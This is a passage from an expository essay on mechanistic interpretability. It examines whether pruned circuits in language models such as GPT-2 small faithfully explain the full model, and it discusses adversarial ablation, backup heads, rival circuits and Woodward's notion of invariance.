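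Some of these changes are compatible with the idealization view. If normalization amplifies a circuit's signal, the circuit exaggerates how much its parts contribute. It may still correctly explain which name the model scores higher, but it can't explain by how much. The pronoun circuit is harder to reconcile with this view. A researcher could truthfully say that the head carries the name's gender to the end of the sentence, since this happens in both networks. If she adds that the head attends to all words equally, she misdescribes how the full model finds the name. Potochnik might allow that falsehood in an account of where the information travels, but not in an account of how the model selects that information.

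Calling the circuit an idealization doesn't make it a good explanation if it follows the wrong rule. In a circuit that outputs the pronoun for the opposite of the second name's gender, the second name is the difference-maker, but the full model relies mainly on the first. The circuit misrepresents the factor that is supposed to explain the pronoun, so it fails both Strevens's test and Potochnik's.

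### Comparing activations before and after pruning

The direct test is to measure explanatory faithfulness, the match between the two networks' activations, at each kept node. Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of node $i$ in the full network on input $x$, $\tilde{a}_i(x)$ its activation in the circuit, and $\bar{a}_i$ its average in the full network. One natural measure of the change is

$$e_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[(\tilde{a}_i(x) - a_i(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[(a_i(x) - \bar{a}_i)^2\right]}.$$

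The measure is 0 if pruning leaves the node's activations unchanged, and 1 if the circuit reproduces them no better than a constant equal to their average.

The researcher should also report the correlation between the two sets of activations. In the example with male and female names, the node's values shift from 0 and +1 to −1 and 0. If the genders are equally common, $e_i$ is 4, which looks bad, but the correlation is 1 because only the baseline has moved. For the question-mark node in the replication, the correlation at the end of a sentence should be low, since the node separates questions from statements only after pruning. A low correlation is more serious, but a shifted baseline can also matter if later neurons respond only to positive values.

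She should compare where each attention head attends as well as what it outputs, which would have exposed the pronoun circuit at once. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for pruned language models, measuring how similar each head's attention pattern is before and after pruning. It also describes suppressive contributions that pruning had decoupled or inverted rather than merely weakened.

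Checking each activation's range separately can miss combinations of activations that the network never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two activations, plotted as a point, always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a combination can activate pathways that the network never normally uses, and those pathways may still produce the expected answer.

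Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models and tried to detect when an intervention succeeded through them. Their range check scored between 0.82 and 1 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This is encouraging, but those interventions replaced one activation at a time, whereas pruning replaces most of the network.

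Comparing activations prompt by prompt is stricter than a range check, because if every kept node has its usual value on a prompt, their combination is normal too. Small differences in many nodes can still add up. To find out whether they matter, the researcher can copy all the kept nodes' activations from the circuit into the intact network at once and see whether its output changes.

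## Whether the discarded parts were really idle

Comparing activations tests the parts a researcher kept. The discarded parts need a separate test, because a network can give the same output after losing many parts at once, even if some of them mattered.

Suppose a network picks "Mary" when a score is positive and "John" when it is negative. On one sentence the main path contributes 2, part A adds 5 and part B subtracts 5, so the score is 2. If a researcher deletes both A and B, the score is still 2, so she counts both as idle. If she deletes only A, the score falls to −3 and the network picks "John". If she deletes only B, the score rises to 7. A search that deletes as much as it can without changing the output will tend to delete such pairs.

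### Removing parts in every combination

A stricter rule would catch the pair. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the strengths at which A and B run, from 0 (deleted) to 1 (normal). The score is then

$$2 + 5r_A - 5r_B.$$

Pruning compares only two settings, both parts at 1 and both at 0. The stricter rule requires the output to stay the same at every setting in between and in every combination. Here the score ranges from −3 to 7, and the network picks "John" whenever $r_B$ exceeds $r_A$ by more than 0.4, so neither part is idle. In general, if $r$ lists the strengths of the $n$ discarded parts and the kept parts stay at full strength, the rule is

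$$f(x;\ r) \approx f(x;\ 1, \dots, 1) \quad \text{for every } r \in [0,1]^n.$$

This is close to Strevens's test for difference-makers, except that his test would vary each part over the values it takes on real inputs.

The rule also matters when researchers combine circuits. Suppose the circuit for a second behavior includes B but not A. Each circuit passes its own tests, but if a researcher joins the two, the main path and B together give −3, and the network picks the wrong name.

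### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method around the stricter rule. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into components, each of which responds to one pattern of activations and produces one pattern of output. The components and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights. About 10,000 of the components have an effect, and the model needs an average of 205 of these at each position in a text.

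Nobody can test every combination of strengths, so Bushnaq and colleagues chose combinations in two ways. In one, they scaled down the supposedly unimportant components by random amounts. In the other, called adversarial ablation, they used gradient ascent to find the amounts that changed the output most. They trained the components so that the output would change little in either case.

Bushnaq and colleagues then froze the components and looked for small sets that explain single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Using an ordinary mask, which deletes all the components outside the set, they found six components that raise the probability to 0.895. The six form two readable routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favors a pronoun. The same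 six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But when the other components were ablated adversarially instead of all being deleted, the probability fell below 0.0005.

A search using both random and adversarial ablations found a set of 150 components, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. Random ablations alone were not enough, since a search using only those found 14 components and the probability also ended below 0.0005.

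Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six components support "her" but do not suppress routes that favor other words. Ordinary pruning deletes those routes along with whatever normally suppresses them, so the circuit doesn't need to suppress them itself. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the example with A and B.

Their second case is the text "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ordinary masking kept 14 components and the adversarial search kept 158. The set of 14 again failed completely under attack. In the set of 158, attention in the second, third and fourth layers carries forward information about the opening bracket. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention components from this set, the closing bracket still had a probability of about 1 under ordinary masking, but only 0.021 under adversarial ablation. Removing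 the same components from the intact model gave 0.015. Ordinary masking therefore missed a layer that the intact model depends on.

That comparison is better evidence than the size of the larger sets. Bushnaq and colleagues write that all 150 components in the "princess" set probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have dropped them. But the search selected for a high probability of "her" under attack, so it may have kept some components because they help withstand the attack, whether or not the model normally relies on them. With everything else deleted, the 150 components give "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with 0.586 in the full model, which suggests that they don't reproduce the model's normal balance.

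Even removing parts from the intact model can mislead. In the bracket case, deleting one component in the last attention layer ruined the prediction, apparently because that component sets the usual size of many later activations. Deleting the layer's other relevant output components lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that ordinary masks probably mislead wherever researchers use them to find subnetworks, which would include a large part of the literature. They did not attack any earlier circuit, and their evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one small model, with each mask fitted to a single prompt. A mask fitted to thousands of sentences is less likely to depend on a cancellation, because the parts would have to cancel on all of them. The claim is plausible for learned masks over very many small parts, but researchers would have to test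 it separately for a circuit such as the indirect-object one.

### How much robustness to demand

The small sets are still informative. The six "princess" components match the strongest routes in the larger set almost exactly, and deleting the last component of the first route from the intact model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The six components give a fair account of where much of the support for "her" comes from, but it would be misleading to say that the other components do nothing.

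Requiring complete robustness to adversarial ablation would also be too strict. Many researchers think that networks store more circuits than they have neurons, and that unused circuits therefore add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Their total is typically only about 0.1, but an adversary that deletes every circuit with a negative contribution can shift the output by about 5. Under the strict rule, none of these circuits is idle, even though an explanation of the output could safely ignore them all.

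Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to one set of strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on a single text. As a practical standard, they suggest testing the ablations that someone might actually want to perform. For example, if an engineer deletes the components a model uses for biology, its answers on other subjects should not change. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

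Their own decomposition is only partly robust. They measured the KL divergence from the original model as they gave the adversary more steps of gradient ascent:

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A long enough attack can therefore wreck the output by changing only components that the method labels unimportant. Even without an attack, a model that kept only the components labeled important predicted text about as well as the original had after just 8% to 12% of its training.

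The result also depends on what counts as one part. If A and B always act together, a researcher could treat them as a single part that contributes nothing, and the adversary could no longer delete one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues note that attacking their simple components separately is stricter than attacking groups of them. Treating A and B as one part is reasonable if they cancel on every input of interest, but if they cancel only on the sentences used for pruning, grouping them hides two parts that matter.

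### Parts that act only after another is gone

Some discarded parts can pass even the strict rule and still matter, because the rule varies them only while the circuit runs normally. A backup that activates only when the main part fails will look idle in every combination.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name-movers when they knocked out all three ordinary name-movers to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified the eight heads that now contributed most to the answer. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name-movers, and the other four had followed different patterns, such as copying both names equally.

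Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because they found similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of what was lost. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top word, lowered it less.

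These two responses are easy to confuse. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early part adds $x$ to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If a researcher deletes the early part, the later part stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. No other part has taken over the early part's function, though the small drop makes it look as if something has made up 70% of the loss.

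Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what researchers call self-repair is generally of this kind. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons. Its strength $\lambda$ was 1 in normal running, 0 when the signal favored neither answer and −1 when it was reversed. For a later part $r$, they modeled the contribution to the answer as

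$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal.

The measurements fitted straight lines fairly well, whereas a part that switched on only after the signal disappeared would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative $\gamma_r$. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Seven followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers conclude that the supposed backups were opposing the signal before anyone ablated it.

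The straight line doesn't quite establish that a part was already active. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the part contributes nothing in normal running and 1 when the signal is removed. Its contribution changes in proportion to the signal, but it is still a dormant backup. To tell whether a part was already active, a researcher has to check its contribution when $\lambda$ is 1, not only the slope. Outside GPT-2 small, the results also come from a single task with a one-word answer.

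Both kinds of response can occur in one model. In an experiment on Pythia-410M reported in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text and removed them one at a time. The backup response grew while the suppression of copied words fell toward zero.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name for the heads in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads move names in ordinary text even without ablation, and that they start doing so on the indirect-object task if they receive the input that the name-movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda's suggested explanation, which they call speculative, is that several heads can do the job and the earliest one to do it removes the signal that the job still needs doing. On this account, the later heads are idle only on sentences where an earlier head has already moved the name. Some heads,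 such as induction heads, don't seem to have replacements of this kind.

### Tests that can find the missing parts

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no measurement of single components in the intact network can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Both can have the same activations, and deleting either one alone can have no effect. The paper therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

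In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the name-movers did similar damage but lowered the figure to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. But the method starts from the main heads, so it can't help a researcher who has misidentified them.

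*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains more generally why one kind of test is not enough, by describing connections as logic gates. An OR gate gives the answer if either input is present, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER sums them. If a researcher corrupts one input to an OR gate in a working network, nothing changes, so she misses that connection. She also misses a connection if she restores only one input to an AND gate in a corrupted network. She has to run both experiments to find all the connections.

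A circuit needs to include only one input to each OR gate to reproduce the output, as in the earlier two-route example. For its removal to make the rest of the network fail, the circuit must include every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

The table shows what two simple deletions reveal about a discarded part:

| Discarded part | Delete it from the intact network | Delete it after removing the main part |
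|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant part | No change | No change |
| One of a canceling pair | Large change | Large change |
| Dormant backup | No change | Large change |
| Part that only opposes the main part | The answer gets stronger | Little change |

In a real network, some effects may still appear only when larger combinations of parts are removed. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals, their circuit's incompleteness scores were about as high as those of the smaller circuit without the backup heads. The sets that caused the worst failures mixed heads from several classes, and they could not say what most of these sets had in common.

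### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

McGrath and colleagues suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality to decide which part is responsible for an output when another part could replace it. Roughly, a part is an actual cause if changing it would change the output while we hold some other parts at the values they actually had. Suppose we delete the name-movers but hold the backups at the outputs they had while the name-movers were running. If the model then stops favoring "Mary", the name-movers were a cause of that output, but a backup that contributes nothing while they run was not.

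*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes nearly this experiment. The researchers removed the name-movers and froze the outputs of the heads they had identified as backups at their usual values, and the margin between the two names fell sharply. The name-movers therefore produce that margin when the network runs normally, even though deleting them alone hardly changes the result.

This gives a reasonable rule for what to include. An explanation of why GPT-2 small picked "Mary" on an ordinary sentence should leave out a dormant backup, but an explanation of why the model still picks "Mary" after someone deletes the name-movers should include it, as should a prediction of what deleting them will do. The explanation for the ordinary sentence should include a counterweight if the question is how strongly the model prefers "Mary", because the counterweight is already lowering the score. It should also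 include parts that cancel only on some sentences, because their balance helps decide the answer.

In their diagram, Wang and colleagues put name-movers and backups in the same circuit but label them separately. To use the diagram correctly, readers need to keep track of which heads act on an ordinary sentence and which act after a knockout. A researcher who relies on an automatically learned mask has to determine for herself when each part acts.

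## Whether it matters that many different subnetworks pass the same tests

A researcher who repeats a search from a different random start often gets a different set of edges that does the task just as well. This second circuit may include parts that the first search discarded. The outputs give her no reason to prefer either circuit, so "the circuit for indirect objects" may not refer to a single circuit.

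### Six circuits in a network of four neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1, and must answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. The network has four neurons, which output 1 under these conditions and 0 otherwise:

- $p$: $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0
- $q$: $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0
- $r$: at least one input is 1
- $s$: both inputs are 1

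It answers "yes" when the score $p + q + r - s$ is above 0.5. The score is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

There are 16 ways to keep or delete the four neurons, and 6 of them give the right answer on every input. Two of the six are minimal, one keeping only $p$ and $q$ and the other only $r$ and $s$. These two work by different steps. The first checks the two "yes" cases separately, while the second checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are.

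A single circuit can also have several interpretations. We can say that the second circuit answers "yes" when $r$ is on and $s$ is off, or that it answers "yes" when $r$ and $s$ differ. Both descriptions fit every input, because $s$ is never on while $r$ is off. To choose between them, we have to force $r$ off and $s$ on. The score is then −1 and the answer is "no", so only the first description is right.

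In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for such cases in small networks trained on Boolean functions like this one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes their two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. The researchers found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

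How many algorithms fit also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between the algorithm and the network. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the translation has no restrictions, causal abstraction can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, suppose that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first and that every input produces a different pattern of activations. A researcher who wants to show that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first can make a lookup table from patterns to values of $a+b$. When the test requires $a+b$ to become 9 while $c$ stays at 3, she uses the table to find the pattern for the input (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12, as the wrong algorithm predicts, but only because she inserted a pattern that already leads to 12. This is less of a problem for pruning, because each node in the subnetwork corresponds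 to the same node in the full network, although the researcher still has some freedom in how she labels the nodes.

Interventions can narrow the choice between subnetworks without settling it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, from a series of LessWrong posts, examines a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Two of its subnetworks, numbers 34 and 44, were right on all four inputs and scored almost the same on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range. When the same neuron in the subnetwork and the full network was set to another of its normal values, number 34's output tracked the full network's slightly more closely than number 44's did. Extreme values did not help distinguish the two, probably because they saturate the neurons. Further tests with counterfactuals did help, but number 34 specifies only which neurons to keep, and several versions of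 it with different connections all had the same score.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

In a network with four possible inputs, it is perhaps unsurprising that many circuits fit. Language tasks have many more inputs, but language models also have many more edges. Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small by adding a penalty to DiscoGP, the method that trains a mask to do the task with everything else set to zero. Once they had a first circuit with edges $R$, they trained a second mask with the extra term

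$$\frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph, $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if the mask is likely to keep edge $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search could still reuse an edge, but at a cost.

On the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, but the two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Miller and colleagues showed that changing the ablation can change the best circuit, but that doesn't explain the difference here, because both circuits used zero ablation.

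Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so A and B share about twice as many, even though the search was trying to avoid overlap. The amount of overlap also varies with the method, as their other results on this task show:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| A and B, by edges | 4.1% |
| A and B, by components | 64.2% |
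| Two DiscoGP circuits without the penalty | 18.5% |
| Least similar pair from Bhaskar and colleagues' method, trained on right answers | 6.4% |
| Least similar pair from the same method, trained to match the full model's probabilities | 34.0% |

The figure for components is less impressive than it looks, because A uses 68% of the components and B uses 73%, so random choices would overlap by about 54%. The last two rows are more informative. A mask that must match all of the full model's probabilities has much less freedom than one that must only choose the right name. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter mask keeps extra edges unrelated to the task. That may be true, but some of the variety among the other circuits probably comes from using too weak a test.

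They also claim that A and B are both active when the model runs normally. Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested each circuit with the rest of the network switched off. One of their results makes it doubtful that B is a complete second route. When they deleted A's edges and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with it. Running B alone, without the shared edges, would show which explanation is right.

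### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the task with the penalty in place. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them. But those 11 edges alone picked the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits share a common core.

To find out whether the core was essential, they searched it for the smallest subnetwork that still worked. They found a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in the second-to-last layer, and then to the output.

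Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so no single edge is necessary. Cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd for a single chain, because the first cut already stops the signal along it. The second cut must therefore disrupt something else.

When they barred all three edges from the search, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. But they found one circuit for sentences where the right answer is the first name, and another for sentences where it is the second. They conclude that the three-edge core is indispensable only if we treat the task as a whole. However, a circuit for sentences with a fixed order can succeed by always picking the name in the same position. Such a circuit wouldn't be doing the indirect-object task, so this result is weak evidence against a common core.

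The attention head in the three-edge circuit is one that Wang and colleagues classified as a negative name-mover. In the intact model, it lowers the score of the correct name. The circuit still picks the correct name, probably because of what the mask removes. The mask keeps only the input that determines what the head copies and deletes the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head should attend to all the words equally. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, it will lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once.

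### Why rival circuits should exist

The theoretical explanation resembles the one for masks on random networks. Chen and colleagues assume that each edge adds its own amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are far more circuits than noticeably different sums, so some circuits must have nearly the same effect.

Suppose a circuit has $s$ of the $E$ available edges, no edge contributes more than $B$ to any output, and the researcher takes $D$ measurements, such as the margin between the two names on $D$ sentences. Two different circuits must agree on every measurement to within $\delta$ if

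$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

The left side counts the possible circuits, and the right side is an upper limit on the number of distinguishable results.

The guarantee covers only a limited number of measurements. The proof counts one edge per attention head and MLP, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small. With that count, the condition holds for at most about 20 measurements, even if $\delta$ is as large as $B$. The experiments used a finer graph, and for circuits of 1,158 edges in that graph, the same calculation gives a limit of about 640. Finding two circuits with little overlap requires a stricter condition.

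The proof also leaves out the normalization steps. More importantly, it shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and it assumes that they stay close to the full model. Rival circuits are unsurprising given the theory, but we can't tell from it how many of them the model uses.

### How much of the difference is noise

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* starts from similar disagreements and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its task, a model has to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is D. The researchers kept this rule fixed and changed only how common the words were. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for four levels of word frequency and a mixture.

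In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same word frequency shared an average of 38.5% of their edges, and two circuits for different frequencies shared 36.6%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new samples. The edges that appeared for only one frequency did nothing by themselves. Adding them to the edges common to all the conditions improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency they came from. The edges common to at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

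They also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling one from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

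This is good evidence that low overlap doesn't imply different mechanisms. The evidence for a single mechanism is less direct, because circuits that succeed on each other's inputs might still use different steps. The researchers swapped internal activations between runs with common and rare words, and the answers changed as expected. But in three of the models the swaps worked best in the last layer, where the answer is already largely determined. The shared edges also included the heads known to do this kind of copying, which is better evidence. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the word to be copied were in the core. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out several independent routes, and that they would have to ablate multiple circuits to find out.

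A coarser description can make circuits look more alike, but it can also hide a failure. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Passing this test can support a claim to have found the right components, but it doesn't show that the selected edges are enough.

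Some of the disagreement also disappears with better estimates of how much each edge matters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improve a method that changes an altered prompt into the original in $K$ small steps. At step $k$, it records an activation $a_k$ and the gradient $g_k$, which is how strongly the output responds to that activation. The old and new scores are

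$$\frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

Suppose the gradient is 3 in the first step and 1 in the second, and the activation stays at 0 during the first step and rises to 10 during the second. The old score is 20, although the activation didn't change when the output was most sensitive to it. The new score is 10. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from different samples of the same data, the circuits found with the new scores agreed with each other at least as well as those found with the old scores, and often better.

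Circuits with better scores still differed between phrasings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits formed two groups by sentence template, overlapping substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. Sparser models may therefore just use the same parts for more tasks.

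Wu and colleagues conclude that the model handles different templates with different circuits. The copying study gives reason for caution, because circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Wu and colleagues do report one case in which a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another. A systematic test of whether each template's circuit works on the other templates would be more convincing.

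### What rival circuits could mean

Researchers can interpret a pair of circuits like A and B in at least four ways. One circuit may be real and the other a product of the search, or both may be parts of one distributed mechanism. Each may be a partial idealization, or an algorithm that both carry out may explain the behavior. To test these interpretations, a researcher can cut the edges found only in A from the intact model, then those found only in B, while measuring the margin between the names.

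| Response | What the researcher should find |
|---|---|
| Only A is real | Cutting A's edges changes the margin, and cutting B's does not |
| One distributed mechanism | Both cuts change the margin, and A and B together reproduce the model's margins and errors better than either alone |
| Partial idealizations | Each circuit answers its own stated question, and varying the parts it omits doesn't change that answer |
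| One shared algorithm | Changing the value at a given step has the same effect in A, in B and in the intact model |

More than one circuit can be real. In the four-neuron network, cutting $p$ and $q$ lowers the "yes" score from 2 to 1, and so does cutting $r$ and $s$. Both pairs contribute all the time, so choosing either as the true circuit would be arbitrary. Mechanists, who would naturally say that only one circuit is real, are still right to reject any circuit that works only because of the ablation. The three-edge circuit is probably an example.

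The four-neuron network fits the distributed response much better, since reproducing the network's score on every input takes all four neurons. Chen and colleagues favor this response for language models, but it means the explanation is no longer small. Their 20 circuits together contain 7,382 edges, or about 23% of the graph. Some of those edges may be harmless extras that the search failed to remove, so the union could greatly overstate the size of the mechanism. The circuits' accuracy figures don't show whether it does, because a circuit can pick the right name every time while producing only half of the margin.

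We can call A and B partial idealizations and keep both if they answer different questions, for example if each circuit handles one sentence template and Wu and colleagues are right about the templates. Keeping both is harder to defend when they are supposed to explain the same answer. In the four-neuron network, the circuit with $p$ and $q$ omits $r$ and $s$ as irrelevant. But if both inputs are 1 and we vary $r$ and $s$ independently, one combination changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The omitted neurons are difference-makers, so the circuit fails Strevens's test. The circuit with $r$ and $s$ fails it too, and each circuit is at best a correct account of half of the score.

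The shared-algorithm response is strongest for the copying task, where the circuits differ in many edges but keep the heads that do the copying. It then matters little which of several interchangeable edges a search selects, much as a minimal model leaves out differences between networks. But the description of the algorithm must specify more than the task. The two minimal circuits in the four-neuron network both compute XOR but use different steps, so they share only the behavior that needed explaining. The researcher must also decide how steps correspond to activations before she runs the test, or she can find the same algorithm in both circuits by using a flexible enough translation.

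Circuits for the indirect-object task may not share an algorithm either. If the three-edge circuit counts how often each name appears, it should not clearly favor either name when both appear twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the store with Mary's dog, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues' circuit steers attention away from the person giving the drink, so it could still pick "Mary".

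## Whether the explanation holds for inputs outside the pruning data

Two circuits can give the same outputs on every sentence a researcher used for pruning but different outputs on others, such as a sentence in which both names appear twice. Testing them on more sentences like those used for pruning won't reveal the difference.

Suppose a network scores film reviews. One part adds 1 for "good" and subtracts 1 for "bad". Another part subtracts 2 when a review contains "not good" and otherwise outputs zero. If "not good" never occurs in the pruning data, a researcher can delete the second part without changing any score on that data. The part also contributes nothing there when run at any strength, in any combination with other discarded parts. The circuit therefore passes even the strict rule for idle parts, but it gives "not good" a score of 1, while the full network gives it −1.

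Narrow data can mislead in other ways too. If a researcher replaces the discarded parts with their averages over the pruning data, those averages may be wrong for other inputs. Two rules may give the same answers on the pruning data but different answers on other inputs, as they did for the pronoun circuits that failed when both people had the same gender.

### The range of invariance

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) gives a way to describe these limits. Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when other things change, and the changes it survives are its range of invariance. The range of the ideal gas law, for example, excludes very high pressures. To explain anything, a relationship must survive at least some interventions on its own variables. Surviving changes in the background is not enough, because accidental patterns do that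 too. For the indirect-object circuit, the variables include which name occurs twice, and the background includes the sentence template and the number of people.

Woodward distinguishes invariance from scope, the number of systems or kinds of system that a relationship describes. A law about one type of spring has narrow scope, but it can still explain the force such a spring exerts if it holds over a reasonable range of stretching. By this standard, a circuit is not defective just because it covers only one kind of sentence.

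It does have to hold throughout some region, and not only at scattered points. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with Galileo's law, which relates the height $h$ of a fall to its duration $t$ by $h = at^2$. They alter it to

$$h + (h-h_0)(h-h_1)\cdots(h-h_n) = at^2.$$

If the chosen heights are 5, 10 and 20 meters, the altered law is exactly right for all three. For a fall of 12 meters, the left side is −100, so no duration satisfies the law. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the law explains nothing, even at the heights where it is right. A circuit that matches the network on a list of prompts could have the same problem, so the researcher needs to test it on other prompts generated by the same stated rule.

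She should therefore report the rule that generates the inputs, the changes she tried, how closely the outputs had to match, and any failures she found. She need not know exactly where the circuit stops working. As Woodward points out, physicists used Maxwell's equations to explain things long before they knew where those equations break down. But she should state the range of inputs her explanation is meant to cover. Joshi and colleagues list generalizing beyond a single distribution among the common mismatches between claims and evidence.

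An explanation that states the range of inputs it covers is more an abstraction than an idealization, and it becomes false only when somebody applies it to other inputs. The researcher has to fix the range before she sees the results, as she does with the purpose of an idealization, and other people have to be able to tell whether a new input falls within it. "Sentences that GPT-2 small gets right" is a poor range because nobody can tell whether a sentence falls within it without running the model and knowing the right answer.

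A narrow range makes an explanation shallower. Adding "for sentences with two names" protects a claim from counterexamples but leaves open what happens with three. Hitchcock and Woodward think explanations become deeper mainly by turning background conditions into variables. Galileo's law treats the Earth's mass and radius as fixed, whereas Newton's laws include them as variables and so also cover a fall on Mars. Similarly, a deeper account of the indirect-object task would show how what the attention heads do changes when a third name appears.

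### Simplified models on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, provided early evidence that a simplified network can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones. They simplified attention heads rather than pruning circuits. In two versions, they simplified the keys and queries, either by keeping only the few directions along which these vary most or by replacing each with the center of a cluster of similar ones. In a third, each head attended only to the token whose key best matched the query.

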